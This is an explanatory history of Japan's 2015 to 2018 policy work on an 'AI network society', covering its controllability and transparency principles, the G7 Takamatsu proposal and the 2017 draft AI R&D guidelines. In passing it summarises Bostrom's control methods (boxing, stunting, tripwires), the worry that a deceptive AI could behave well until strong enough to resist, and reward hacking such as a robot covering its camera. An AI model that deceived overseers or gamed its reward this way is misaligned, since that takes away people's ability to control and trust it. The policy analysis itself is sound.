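# Japan's "AI Network Society" and its principle of controllability

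## What Japan meant by an AI network society (2015 to 2016)

In Japanese policy, an AI network society is one that depends on many AI systems working over communications networks, often with one another as well as with people. Expert groups under Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which is responsible for telecommunications, developed the idea in 2015 and 2016. They hoped to work out what such a society should look like before it arrived. Their work led to proposed principles for AI developers, including one that people must be able to control AI systems.

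Telecommunications officials took up AI because the experts expected it to reach people mostly through networks, which were already the ministry's responsibility. Some members of the 2016 group argued that the ministry, as the body in charge of communications policy, should keep assessing competition as AI systems were linked together and data became concentrated in a few hands. Industrial ambition also played a part. The ministry's *「インテリジェント化が加速するＩＣＴの未来像に関する研究会」 第５回 議事概要* (2015), the minutes of a meeting on 12 June that year, records State Minister Nishime expressing to the experts a hope that Japan would lead the world in the field.

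### From intelligent ICT to AI networking

That meeting was held by a study group that the ministry had started in February 2015 under Jun Murai of Keio University. The group's final report, the ministry's *インテリジェント化が加速する ICT の未来像に関する研究会 報告書 2015* (2015), dealt with "intelligent ICT", meaning information and communications technology that can take over or support mental work such as recognising, judging and creating. Networks were already prominent in the report. Its English abstract, the ministry's *Report 2015* (2015), lists three sources of change: highly intelligent machines, machines becoming more sophisticated as networks develop between them, and people connecting directly to those networks.

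Murai's group also discussed the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted for 2045. Most members thought that by then AI would beat people at some things but would not match them overall if physical and social life were included. Over a longer period, they thought it could surpass people. They called it certain that AI would become capable of advanced judgement and creation before then, and thought that policy should assume this and that it mattered more than the date of the singularity. They left five tasks for later work: principles for research and development, ethical and legal questions, privacy, the design of society, and studies of impact and risk. In their draft, which the ministry circulated as *インテリジェント化が加速するＩＣＴの未来像に関する研究会 第５回 議事次第* (2015), they used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as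 a reference point but wanted more concrete guidance, including final human control.

The ministry set up a second group in February 2016 to take up these tasks. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and Murai stayed on as an adviser. The ministry's summary of the group's interim report (2016) lists 36 members, including lawyers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. The group's original name referred to assessing the impact of increasingly intelligent ICT. At the first meeting, the members decided that AI networking, a narrower topic, was the central development, and at the second they renamed the group after it.

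The group published its interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), roughly "The Wisdom Network Society That AI Networking Opens Up", on 15 April 2016. The report defined AI networking as building and improving information and communications networks that have AI among their components, and called such a network an AI network system. It distinguished AI networking from the internet of things, which connects objects so that they can collect and use data. Intelligent ICT also included virtual reality and brain–machine interfaces, which connect people to objects and to each other, but the group expected AI network systems to make up most of it in time.

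The members explained in a footnote why they studied networks and not single AI systems. They granted that AI can work without any connection, but they expected unconnected AI to go online gradually, and most of it was already technically capable of doing so. For convenience, they therefore treated AI in general as a component of a network system. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the category almost as broad as AI itself.

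### The four stages

The group borrowed its four stages from the 2015 report, putting AI and AI network systems where Murai's group had written "intelligent ICT".

In the first stage, AI helps people without coordinating with other AI, though it may use the internet. The examples are office work: searching case law for a law firm, finding similar medical cases, and screening for an insurer. The group thought AI was already starting to surpass people in knowledge and search speed in narrow fields like these.

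Then AI systems form networks among themselves, and parts of society begin to adjust automatically. For example, a self-driving car's on-board system works with sensors and servers on roadside utility poles to send the cars behind it real-time information about the state of the road. The group expected that there would later be AI systems with different specialities, other AI systems that could coordinate them, and an automatic exchange of what each had learned. The draft from Murai's group had described a system that startles a child who is about to run into a crossing, so that the child stops.

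In the next stage, technology enhances human abilities. Sensors sharpen people's senses, robotic devices extend their bodies, and decoding brain activity connects their minds directly to digital information. Murai's group imagined people moving an artificial limb or a robot by thought. Some might do their office work from home through the robot.

In the final stage, people and AI network systems coexist. The systems surround people, and almost everyone needs them every day. The group compared AI at this stage to the air, a capable butler, or a relative or friend with whom people share troubles and pleasures.

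The group attached risks to each stage, with hacking and accidents present from the start and loss of control appearing only in the last. It described the progression as continuous and fluid, and called its timing of the risks provisional. But the four stages involve different kinds of change, and a later stage does not always depend on the earlier ones. Linking cars to roadside sensors connects machines to each other. Decoding brain activity connects machines to bodies, and can be done without linked cars. Coexistence concerns how much people depend on AI, and a person could treat a single, unconnected AI system as a friend without any of the earlier steps.

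### The Wisdom Network Society

The stages describe how technology might develop. The group also coined a name for the society it thought Japan ought to aim for, 智連社会, or the Wisdom Network Society (WINS) in English. The name plays on two characters that are both read *chi*, 知 for knowledge and information and 智 for wisdom. Earlier Japanese policy had aimed at societies built on 知, and the group wanted the next one to be built on 智. It ordered the terms as follows.

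| Term | The group's definition |
|---|---|
| Data | Fragmentary facts, numbers and characters |
| Information | Combinations of data to which someone has given meaning |
| Knowledge | A systematic accumulation of data and information |
| Intelligence | The function of analysing data, information and knowledge to create more of them |
| Wisdom | The human ability to deal with things by using intelligence, on the basis of data, information and knowledge |

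The last two rows are the most important. They define intelligence as a function, which a machine can have, and wisdom as a human ability, which rules out machines however capable they become. This keeps a place for people at the top of the scheme only by definition, and gives no evidence that people would go on making the decisions that matter.

In the Wisdom Network Society, people coexist with AI network systems and freely and safely create, circulate and connect data, information and knowledge. This builds a "network of wisdom", and people, things and events cooperate across distance in every field, which makes creative and vigorous development possible. Much of this definition comes from the IT Basic Act of 2000. The Act set the goal of an "advanced information and telecommunications network society", in which people freely and safely obtain, share and send information or knowledge around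 the world, with the same creative and vigorous development as the result. The group mostly changed the verbs, so that people make new information with the help of AI and join it together instead of only passing it along.

The group returned to the concept in its final report of 20 June 2016, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* ("The Impact and Risks of AI Networking"), where it used different Japanese particles to distinguish the Wisdom Network Society from the final stage of AI networking. In the final stage, people *and* AI network systems coexist (人間と), which describes a state of affairs, whereas in the Wisdom Network Society it is people *who* coexist with the systems (人間が), which describes something people do. The group said it made this distinction deliberately, because people should be at the centre of society and put the systems to use. It also explained that an AI network system is a physical thing,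 while the "network of wisdom" is only a way to picture people's abilities working together.

Its members admitted that life in such a society was extremely difficult to describe from the standpoint of AI networking alone. The June report is cheerful elsewhere, but it includes one worry. If people linked through AI stopped pursuing happiness in their own ways, and their ideas of happiness became alike, what would happen to a social order that leaves each person responsible for seeking their own?

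Eight basic ideas were to guide the way there. In brief:

1. Everyone shares in the benefits of AI network systems.
2. People use the systems as autonomous individuals, with their dignity intact.
3. Innovative research and fair competition supply varied and advanced systems.
4. Technical and institutional means secure the controllability and transparency of the systems.
5. Stakeholders of many kinds take part democratically in decisions about the systems.
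6. Physical space and cyberspace work in harmony.
7. Cooperation across distance keeps local communities lively.
8. Distributed international cooperation helps to solve global problems.

The fourth later developed into the controllability principle. Its combination of technical and institutional means is sensible, because a working stop button is of little use if nobody has the authority to press it.

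On 22 January 2016 the Cabinet adopted a science and technology plan built around a rival vision called Society 5.0, an effort to create a "super-smart society" that merges cyberspace with the physical world. The plan places this new society after the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The 2016 study group argued, again in a footnote, that the two visions were compatible because Society 5.0 started from science and technology and the linking of things into systems, while the Wisdom Network Society started from what people do with data, information and knowledge. The two visions do not contradict each other, but they overlap heavily, and a reader in 2016 could fairly have asked why the government needed both.

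### The 121 trillion yen forecast

The group also forecast that Japan's yearly output in 2045 would be 121 trillion yen higher with AI networking than without it, within a range of 44 to 188 trillion. Output here means the total value of goods and services sold, including what companies buy from one another. Gross domestic product, which subtracts those purchases, would be 68 trillion yen higher, within a range of 23 to 111 trillion.

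The Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, did the calculation. Between late January and early March 2016, it interviewed experts on seven groups of industries and collected at least five answers for each group. It then used the answers in a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs. For the baseline, the forecasters extended to 2045 a Cabinet Office projection with nominal growth of around 1.5% a year. The headline figure is based on the average of the experts' answers, and the ends of the range are based on the lowest and highest answers.

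A forecast reaching almost thirty years ahead could rest on as few as 35 answers. Its range shows how much the chosen experts disagreed, but doesn't measure how wrong they might all be. The interim report also describes the GDP gain as real, although the baseline assumes nominal growth, and doesn't explain how the two fit together. The forecast may also be too low in one respect, because the forecasters counted only direct effects, such as greater efficiency and better products, and left out indirect effects, such as the growth of regional economies.

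The 121 trillion yen figure includes the effects of the internet of things, big data and robots, and it does not isolate the gains from AI systems working together. Several of the gains the group listed, such as automated financial advice and product recommendations, seem possible with AI systems working alone. The figure is best read as a rough guess at the value of digital automation in general.

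### What the network framing adds

The network framing helps identify risks that arise between systems. Two AI systems can each work as their developers intended and still cause problems when they interact, and a developer who tests only one of them will miss these problems. Murai's group identified this risk in 2015. The 2016 group put it in a separate category, along with communications network faults that stop AI from working properly.

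It also raised questions familiar to telecommunications regulators. For the stage when AI systems work alone, the members worried about platform companies gathering data in their clouds. Once the systems link up, a company could refuse to connect a competitor's AI or offer it worse terms. The group therefore proposed work on common data formats, the ability of different AI systems to work together, and ways to settle disputes between companies over connection. It also recorded an opinion that a network of AI systems might be more efficient than a single "monster AI". The group offered no evidence for this opinion, though the picture of many linked systems owes a good deal to it.

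The group asked for controllability of "AI network systems", a term that covers both a single AI program with an internet connection and the linked traffic systems of a whole country. Control means different things in these two cases. The operator of one program can usually switch it off, but a network that runs across dozens of companies may have no single operator, and switching off part of it could harm people who rely on the rest.

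"Automatic adjustment and harmony", the promised result of the stage in which AI systems coordinate, is similarly vague. For example, it doesn't specify whose journeys linked systems should slow down to smooth a city's traffic. The group wanted democratic participation in such decisions but left the procedure to later work.

The definition also changed. *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究*, a later summary of research on competition in AI networks, defines AI networking as AI systems connecting to a network and coming to work with other AI systems or other kinds of systems. AI that merely uses the internet, which was the group's opening stage in 2016, would not obviously qualify under that wording.

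## The first controllability principle and its proposal to the G7 (April to June 2016)

The 2016 study group wanted "technical and institutional means" to secure controllability, which was too general for a developer to act on. In the last chapter of the ministry's interim report, the group tried to be more specific by drafting eight principles, including controllability, for research and development on any AI that could become part of an AI network system.

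The members modelled their principles on the privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These guidelines have no legal force, but governments and companies refer to them. Fumio Shimpo, a legal scholar, had already proposed eight principles for robots along the same lines, and the group cited them. One member is on record as saying that the drafters would need to balance an accelerator, a steering wheel and a brake.

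### The text of the principle

The group wrote in a single sentence that people should be able to control AI network systems. Below this principle, it listed eight items in three parts.

| Part | Items in April 2016 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risk of unintended events when many kinds of AI mix on a network |
| | Assess the same risk when users or third parties modify an AI |
| | Assess the same risk when an AI modifies itself |
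| Design and implementation | Examine how to control an AI's capabilities |
| | Examine how to control an AI's motives |
| | Ensure that the AI network system behaves consistently |
| Management | Examine how to allocate control rights within the system |
| | Examine how to control AI by separating networks through virtualisation |

All the listed risks can arise after a developer has finished testing. A developer can try to anticipate what customers will change, but has no list of all the systems the AI will interact with. In June the group recorded the opinion that companies would have to test their systems together, across national borders, to see how the systems behaved on a shared network.

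Control rights determine who may give a system orders and whose order takes priority when two people disagree. The group asked how to allocate these rights but left the question open. The group's other management tool, virtualisation, lets an operator run several separate networks on the same cables and machines. The operator could move a misbehaving AI to a separate network without unplugging anything. This works best where a single company runs the equipment.

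In its final report of June 2016, the group kept all eight items and added another under management, on how to control an AI after a break cuts the network off from the AI's range of control. The report gave no example, but one might be a traffic AI that loses its link to half of a city's signals. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the AI should do with the signals it can still reach and what the others should do on their own. The addition was needed because the group had proposed separating networks as a means of control, and doing so creates breaks of this kind.

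Seven of the eight items in April were topics for study, of which three were risks to assess and four were matters to examine. The other required developers to deliver consistent behaviour, but the group did not define consistency, so it is hard to see how a developer could have broken the principle.

### Capability control and motivation control

In its footnotes, the group cited *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a source for both kinds of control. It cited pages 129 to 138 for capability control and pages 138 to 143 for motivation control. For motivation control, it also cited a book on the singularity by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan.

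Bostrom writes about an AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, compares the developer's position with that of an employer who wants an employee to carry out instructions. The developer cannot rely on watching how the AI behaves, because a clever system with bad aims could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The two remaining options are capability control and what Bostrom calls motivation selection. According to the EA Forum's wiki, the first restricts what an AI can do and the second restricts what it wants to do.

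The book describes four methods of capability control, which the IEET, a technology think tank, sets out in an article on the chapter. Boxing confines the system physically or by restricting the channels through which it can affect the world. Incentive methods arrange the system's environment so that it has its own reasons to behave well. Stunting limits its abilities, for example by giving it slower hardware or less information. Tripwires are automatic checks that react to signs of danger, usually by shutting the system down.

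The ministry's group gave three examples of capability control that closely follow Bostrom's methods, but it left out incentives. Restricting access to the outside world and to communications networks is what he calls boxing, and limiting abilities is what he calls stunting. An emergency stop resembles his tripwire, except that someone may need to press it, whereas a tripwire works automatically.

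Bostrom also lists four ways to shape a system's motives. A developer can write down rules or goals (direct specification), give the system modest aims (domesticity), or give it a procedure for working out what to value (indirect normativity). The developer can also start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent (augmentation). The group's examples were setting rules and goals, procedures for value judgements, and the reward function, a formula that scores a learning system's behaviour and so steers what it learns. The first two examples correspond roughly to direct specification and indirect normativity.

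Bostrom worried about a capable system working against its makers. He thought people had to put these methods in place before an AI became superintelligent, since afterwards it might be able to resist them. The group applied the same methods to case-law searches and self-driving cars. This is sensible, since a stop button is useful on almost any machine. But many of the group's risks came from systems that break down or interact badly, so the methods do less against the risks it cared about most.

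Boxing is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI network society. The group wanted AI systems to connect, but its leading example of capability control was to restrict their connections. A fully boxed AI is no longer part of an AI network system. In practice, developers would have to decide how much access to allow, and the group gave no guidance on this.

### Transparency

Under the transparency principle of April 2016, people should be able to explain and verify how an AI network system behaves. The group wanted developers to keep algorithms from becoming black boxes and to give AI some ability to explain itself. It also proposed work on recording what an AI does and translating what it has learned into symbols people can read.

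In June the group sorted these items under two headings, verification and explanation. Verification covers records of behaviour and visibility into how an AI evaluates its options and draws inferences. Explanation covers the AI's ability to account for its behaviour and people's ability to decode what it has learned. For example, a log can be enough to verify that a car braked at a certain moment but not to explain why. The members also moved an item on openness out of the principle and into a section on cooperation between AI systems. They recognised that a later guideline would have to settle which kinds of AI needed verification and explanation, and how much.

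Control depends on transparency, because an operator who cannot see what a system is doing won't know when to stop it, and a developer who sets a reward function needs to check what the system learned from it. The group seems to have agreed, since in June it wrote two scenarios about opaque robots and listed loss of control as a possible consequence of both.

The group did not discuss that transparency also depends on control. A record of bad behaviour prevents nothing unless somebody can act on it, and an AI that can modify itself might alter the part that keeps the record. The two aims sometimes conflict, because an operator who cuts a dangerous AI off from the network may no longer be able to see what it is doing.

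### Twenty robot scenarios

In April, the group had divided the risks of AI networking into two classes. The first is functional risks, which arise when a system fails to work as it should and cover security, communications networks, opacity and loss of control. The second is risks to legal order and people's rights: accidents, crime, harm to consumers, loss of privacy, threats to human dignity and autonomy, and threats to democracy and government.

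The group also distinguished risks whose probability and size people can estimate, such as drone accidents, from uncertain risks, such as humanity losing control of AI network systems. It expected this second risk only in the last of its four stages, because it had in mind highly autonomous systems acting out of human control. For uncertain risks, it recommended thinking through several scenarios in advance.

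In June the group tried this out on robots, which it chose because they are physical objects and people can picture what might go wrong with them. The members wrote twenty scenarios, two for each of the ten risks, which the ministry's summary slides set out in tables. Some are ordinary, such as a hacker using a robot to steal data. In another, a robot dog stops singing when the company behind the service goes bankrupt, and the shock damages its elderly owner's health. In the strangest, which the group gave a low probability, abandoned "stray robots" band together to demand the vote.

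One of the loss-of-control scenarios begins with an attacker who takes over a robot's built-in software or sends it a false update. The group placed this in the first stage and rated it unlikely but very harmful. Other robots might then go out of control too, or stop. The remedy was to disconnect the robot from the network, stop or restart it, and then restore it.

The group concluded from such cases that small, local losses of control could come much earlier than it had expected in April, so work on them should start soon. It also concluded that a failure in one robot could spread through the network to others, so people would have to deal with chains of failures across the whole system.

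Both conclusions are plausible, but the exercise could not confirm them. The members invented the scenarios and assigned the stages themselves, so the early dates were their own assumptions. They had also widened the meaning of "loss of control". In April it meant an autonomous AI running wild, and by June it included a hacked robot and a car whose driver could not take over. The wider meaning is more useful because it covers failures that engineers can work on now, but it accounts for much of the change in timing.

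The group called the scenarios trial examples, did not consider them complete, and expected to revise them continually. One member commented, on record, that listing risks might slow the response to unlisted ones.

### A driver who has lost the skill

The other loss-of-control scenario concerns a "level 3" car, which drives itself but needs a person to take over when it cannot handle a situation. The car develops a fault on the road, and the driver cannot intervene, either because their driving skills have faded from long reliance on the car or because the machinery is in poor condition.

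The group placed the scenario in the first stage, in the 2020s, and rated both its probability and its harm as medium. Accidents and the loss of a means of transport were secondary risks. Assessors were to consider the danger to the driver and the effects on related vehicles and the traffic system.

The group did not define "medium". Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100,000 such cars each hand over control once a year. There would be 100 failures a year if one driver in a thousand could not cope, and ten if it were one in ten thousand. Either number could count as medium, but a regulator might respond quite differently to each.

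In the group's scheme, risk management meant identifying the people involved and their interests, finding the causes, making improvements and then reviewing them. For this scenario, the group suggested monitoring, as well as tests and courses to maintain drivers' skills. It did not name the people involved, but they would probably include the driver, the carmaker and the licensing authority, and their interests would differ. The carmaker, for example, might object to compulsory driving practice because it could make a self-driving car less appealing to buyers.

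The last step was communication, which here meant educating drivers and sharing information in an emergency.

The controllability principle has a gap where this scenario is concerned. All its items concern machines, networks and the allocation of control rights, not whether the person with the right to take control is still able to do so. The group published the scenario and the revised principle in the same report but did not connect them. In another scenario, linked cars share false information until the traffic system breaks down, and the group proposed preparing for a manual response. If that means people driving their own cars, it relies on the skill that the group expected some of them to lose.

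### The proposal at Takamatsu

The ministry took the principles abroad before the group had finished its work. On 16 April, the day after the interim report came out, The Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) described a Japanese plan for international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply", but the proposal Japan made two weeks later was much softer.

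The G7 ministers responsible for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu, in western Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016. It was their first such meeting in about twenty years, according to the ministry's page on the event, *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting*. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired it. She handed out a short document in English, the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight principles:

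1. Transparency: people can explain and verify the behaviour of the AI network system.
2. User assistance: the system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
3. Controllability: "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".
4. Security: the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
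6. Privacy: the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
7. Ethics: research and development respects human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. Accountability: researchers and developers are accountable to users and others with a stake.

The line on controllability gives a circular definition. The ministry had left out the three parts, along with capability control, motivation control and everything else that gave the principle content. This probably made the line easier to accept, since a government could welcome it without taking a view on emergency stops or reward functions. The handout's only request was to begin discussing an international guideline that people would take into account in research and development.

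Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries lead this discussion with help from the OECD and other international bodies, and that companies, academics, governments and the public take part. According to the June report, the other countries supported her. In the documents from the meeting, the ministers committed to considering the wider social and economic effects of new technologies such as AI when making policy. An annex on cooperation covers discussion and information sharing about possible future principles for networked AI, but the ministers did not adopt any of the eight principles.

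On 2 June 2016 Japan's Cabinet adopted a growth strategy that called for AI development principles that other countries could refer to. It gave transparency and controllability as examples of what the principles should cover.

The international discussion moved more slowly. The G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017. In an annex that Tsuchiya (2018) quotes in a conference presentation, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. They also recognised "the need for further information sharing and discussion".

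## The 2017 draft guidelines and the objections to them (October 2016 to 2018)

After the Takamatsu meeting, Japan had the other G7 countries' support for discussing AI guidelines, but it had drafted only eight short principles. In October 2016 the ministry set up a new expert body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to expand them and to study the social, economic, ethical and legal problems of AI networking. Osamu Sudo, who had led the 2016 study group, also chaired the Conference, according to the ministry's call for comments.

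The Conference first met on 31 October and gave the detailed work on the principles to a subcommittee. Its secretariat, part of the ministry's research institute, wrote a series of issues papers. It finished one version on 13 December, presented another at the Conference's second meeting two days later, and published a third on 28 December for comment until 31 January 2017. Almost every proposal in these papers is phrased as a question, roughly "how about requiring this?". The secretariat's January 2017 report also prints members' comments next to the proposals, which shows where the experts disagreed.

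The Conference released the result on 28 July 2017. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) gives its title as "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The document was deliberately a draft. Tsuchiya explained that the Conference prepared it for bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, believing that guidelines shared across borders would help increase the benefits of AI systems and reduce their risks. According to *AI R&D GUIDELINES*, the OECD's catalogue entry on the draft, the aim was still a human-centred Wisdom Network Society.

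### The nine principles

The Conference kept the eight principles from Takamatsu and added one on collaboration. In the order that the secretariat proposed in December 2016, and with some of the content it suggested for each, they were:

1. Collaboration: AI systems can connect to one another and work together.
2. Transparency: people can verify and explain what an AI does.
3. Controllability: AI stays under control.
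4. Security: an AI works as intended and withstands interference, physical attack and accidents.
5. Safety: an AI does not endanger anyone's life or body. If it has to decide whom to protect first, its developers explain how they designed it to choose.
6. Privacy: an AI respects people's private lives, personal data, communications and biological data.
7. Ethics: developers respect human dignity and autonomy, and try to prevent discrimination that comes from biased training data.
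8. User assistance: an AI gives users timely information, real choices and warnings in an emergency.
9. Accountability: developers explain the benefits and risks of their AI to users and to society.

The secretariat argued for the collaboration principle on the grounds that linked systems would bring greater benefits and that fair competition depended on companies being able to link them. One member, Hayashi, pointed out that a company can influence who gets to connect if it owns a patent required by a technical standard. Another member, Jitsuzumi, thought companies should still be free to refuse a connection for security reasons. This is the old conflict between connecting AI systems and confining them. The secretariat replied only in general terms that the principle should also help limit the risks of collaboration.

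It wanted collaboration at the top of the list because the guidelines were about networks. The alternative order began with transparency and controllability, which, unlike connection, are problems specific to AI. One argument for putting collaboration first was that people often quote only the first two or three items of a list, so this order would lead them to mention a benefit as well as the risks.

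### Scope and legal force

The secretariat proposed that the guidelines cover every developer and any AI that could be connected to a network, however narrow its function. It exempted work in a closed space, such as a laboratory cut off from the outside, mainly out of respect for academic freedom. Developers working there would still have to prepare their AI to meet the principles by the time they connected it or put it to use.

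Whether a company counted as a developer depended on whom it was dealing with. If a company combined its own image-recognition AI with a supplier's language AI and sold the result as a service, it was a developer in relation to its customers and a user in relation to its supplier. This treated supply chains realistically, but a company had to work out its role separately for each relationship.

All of this was to be soft law, a framework that countries would share without being bound by it. The secretariat had in mind a recommendation by the OECD's Council with the principles attached, and such recommendations are not legally binding. It argued against legal regulation only where it discussed collaboration between systems and the promotion of AI networking. It wrote that AI was in its infancy and that it was too early even to consider legal rules on those matters. Until harm became clearly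 likely, it said, governments should watch developments, exchange good practice and find ways to settle disputes. Jitsuzumi argued more broadly that nobody could foresee everything, so the Conference should set basic principles and leave the details to later generations.

The secretariat looked for ways to give the principles some force. Governments could take them into account when buying AI or funding research. An independent body could certify AI whose developers volunteered information about it, and users who had relied on that information could face less liability. The service provider or developer would then take on a suitable share of the liability, so that victims would not be left without compensation. Insurers might charge less for AI that met the principles. The secretariat was prepared to recommend legislation in particular fields for matters such as human rights, which it thought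 people should not trade against other interests.

### What developers had to do about control

The 2016 study group had mostly listed topics for research. The December papers made controllability more like a procedure, with work for developers before and after release.

Before release, a developer would verify and validate the AI. The secretariat used "verification" for checking formal consistency and "validation" for checking that the AI is suitable in substance. For example, a warehouse robot could pass verification by following its specification perfectly, but fail validation because the specification left out that people walk through the warehouse.

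The secretariat named several risks that these checks should cover. One was reward hacking, in which an AI formally achieves its goal but acts against its designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. The secretariat took this idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that was then about six months old. Another risk was function creep, in which people use an AI for something its developer never planned. The secretariat also kept two risks from the 2016 text: modification by users or third parties, and unexpected results when many kinds of AI mix.

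If loss of control was likely, or its likelihood was uncertain, the developer would also experiment on the AI in a closed space with no outside connection. The developer would then need a safe way to move it into an open society, where unexpected things happen. One member, Kurihara, suggested an "AI ranch" for such experiments. He was particularly concerned about swarms, because a group of simple systems can behave very differently from any of its members. Such group behavior is a problem for the whole procedure, since a closed test can only cover the other systems that the developer thinks to include.

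After release, people or "other trustworthy AI" would supervise the system and would have to be able to stop, disconnect or repair it. The secretariat suggested technical standards for emergency stops. Itakura, another member, warned that an emergency stop could itself cause accidents and confusion, and said developers also needed to plan how control would pass to a person. This concern is close to the 2016 group's scenario of the driver who has lost the skill to take over.

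The reference to trustworthy AI is a notable change from the 2016 principle, which was about control by people. Kurihara thought having machines check machines might be a breakthrough, and Hori, also a member, expected that a whole network might need AI dedicated to controlling other AI. They were probably right that people could not watch everything. But the secretariat did not define "trustworthy", and somebody would still have to be able to control the supervising AI.

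### What changed from 2016

| Item in June 2016 | In the proposals of December 2016 |
|---|---|
| Risk from many kinds of AI mixing | Kept, as something to check before release |
| Risk from modification by users or third parties | Kept, in the same way |
| Risk from an AI modifying itself | Became an open question about how to supervise self-improvement |
| Capability control | No longer an item of its own, though stopping, disconnecting and closed testing remained |
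| Motivation control | No longer an item of its own, though reward hacking was a new risk to check |
| Consistent behaviour | Survived only as the formal check called verification |
| Allocation of control rights | Absent |
| Separation of networks by virtualisation | Absent |
| Control after a break in the network | Absent |

All three management items were dropped. The secretariat reprinted the 2016 text directly above members' comments and its own proposals, so the omission was easy to see, but it gave no reason. Hori had even suggested spreading control rights among citizens. The items concerned who runs a network and what happens when part of it is cut off. They may have been dropped because a single developer can do little about either. Without them, the principle was easier to follow but had less to do with networks.

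The consultation had a similar effect. Someone objected that the developer of AI software could not guarantee control, security or safety alone, and that the Conference should address those who build AI systems or networks. In the ministry's table of objections and replies, the Conference agreed to apply the principles to AI systems, which it defined as systems that contain AI software, such as robots and cloud services. This was fair to software developers. But the 2016 principle had applied to AI network systems, and the Conference explained only why it had not applied the principles at the level of software. It did not explain who would be responsible for the network as a whole.

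The strength of the demand also changed. In its paper for the 15 December meeting, the secretariat asked whether closed tests and effective supervision would be needed. By 28 December it was proposing that developers "should" ensure them. After the consultation, the Conference said developers were expected to keep controllability in mind, as far as the technology they used allowed.

### Transparency within reason

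In 2016 the study group had wanted developers to keep algorithms from becoming black boxes. By December the secretariat had accepted that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, often produced black boxes, and it used this as a reason to ask less of developers.

The ministry's summary of the issues paper divided what an AI does into inputs and outputs, communications, and judgements. Its proposal covered AI that could threaten life, safety or other important rights, and AI used for major decisions about individuals. It proposed that developers of these systems ensure people could verify the inputs, outputs and communications. For judgements, developers would only have to try to make verification possible, within technically and economically reasonable limits. The same limits applied to explaining the AI's behaviour.

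For example, a bank could keep a complete record of each application to its lending system and each decision, and an auditor could check it. Working out why the system refused a particular customer might be much harder, and the developer would only have to try, even though the reason is probably what the customer most wants to know.

The papers do give reasons for this change. One member, Maruyama, had warned that a high standard of transparency could hold back AI development, and proposed "reasonable transparency" instead of complete transparency. Another member, Yuasa, asked where the logs would be stored and who would pay for it, and noted that they could threaten privacy. A third, Endo, thought the requirement should depend on whether the AI made the final decision or only advised a person who did.

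After the consultation, the Conference applied the idea of reasonableness more widely. It dropped the stricter duty to ensure verification of inputs and outputs from its explanation of the principle. Under the new wording, it was desirable for developers to pay attention to verifying inputs and outputs and explaining the results of judgements, as far as was reasonable for the technology and its use.

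### The objections and the replies

The ministry's table lists 18 main points from the consultation without naming who made them. The most direct objection to controllability was that the principle was hardly feasible, because it was unclear whether AI could be stopped safely. The objector wanted the Conference to accept the limits of control and write a principle for deciding which risks society could tolerate.

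The Conference replied that its principles were not standards that developers had to meet. Developers should do what their technology allowed and then account for what they had done, including the limits of their control. For instance, a company selling a delivery robot that cannot always stop safely on a slope would be expected to tell its customers so. This answers the objection that the principle is impossible to meet, but only by turning much of it into a duty to disclose. The Conference did not address who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

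Members had similar doubts. Kuze said that transparency and controllability were difficult to guarantee but that something had to be done, and recommended looking closely at how people would use each AI. Maruyama pointed out that a machine-learning system's behavior depends on the data its users feed it, and concluded that the developer's responsibility should be limited. Jitsuzumi did not want to constrain developers at all. Tanizaki objected that users should not have to take on whatever responsibility developers avoided.

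On transparency, one respondent argued that deep learning was not a black box, at least to researchers, and asked whether a system could count as transparent if researchers understood what data they had put in and how they had trained it. The Conference instead required developers to be able to verify the inputs and outputs and explain the results, and to be ready to account for these to users. This was a better test, because researchers who know how they trained a system cannot necessarily explain a particular decision. It might also be hard to pass, which is presumably why the Conference wrote in the reasonable limits.

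Fear of slowing research had the most visible effect on the draft. A respondent argued that certification by an independent body would discourage free development and hold AI back. The Conference deleted the voluntary scheme, explaining that people might mistake it for a compulsory public system. The deletion weakened the secretariat's plan to use the market, because users need reliable evidence of which AI meets the principles before they can prefer it. Without certification, they would depend more on developers' own claims.

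Other respondents thought the text was too vague to apply. One asked for a published list of examples that satisfied each principle, tested in special zones and improved through public discussion. The Conference declined to include one in the guidelines because suitable measures varied by field and the technology was changing quickly, but it expected standards bodies to publish recommended models. Another respondent wanted countries to agree on how much each principle required. In response, the Conference offered dialogue and the exchange of good practice. Both answers are understandable for soft law, but they left developers in 2017 with no way to show that an AI was controllable enough.

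The secretariat at first left "AI" undefined because researchers disagreed on its meaning. Respondents said this could discourage ordinary software development, so the Conference defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs while in use, for example by learning from data. Read strictly, this definition could exclude a system that stops learning before anyone uses it.

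In May 2018 Preferred Networks, a Japanese deep-learning company, made a similar complaint to a different government body, the council drafting principles for a human-centred AI society. The company observed that techniques from earlier periods of AI research had become ordinary programming, and expected the same to happen to deep learning. It said that if the council meant intelligent information systems in general, it had to specify which ones it was discussing each time, because the argument would change greatly with the system.

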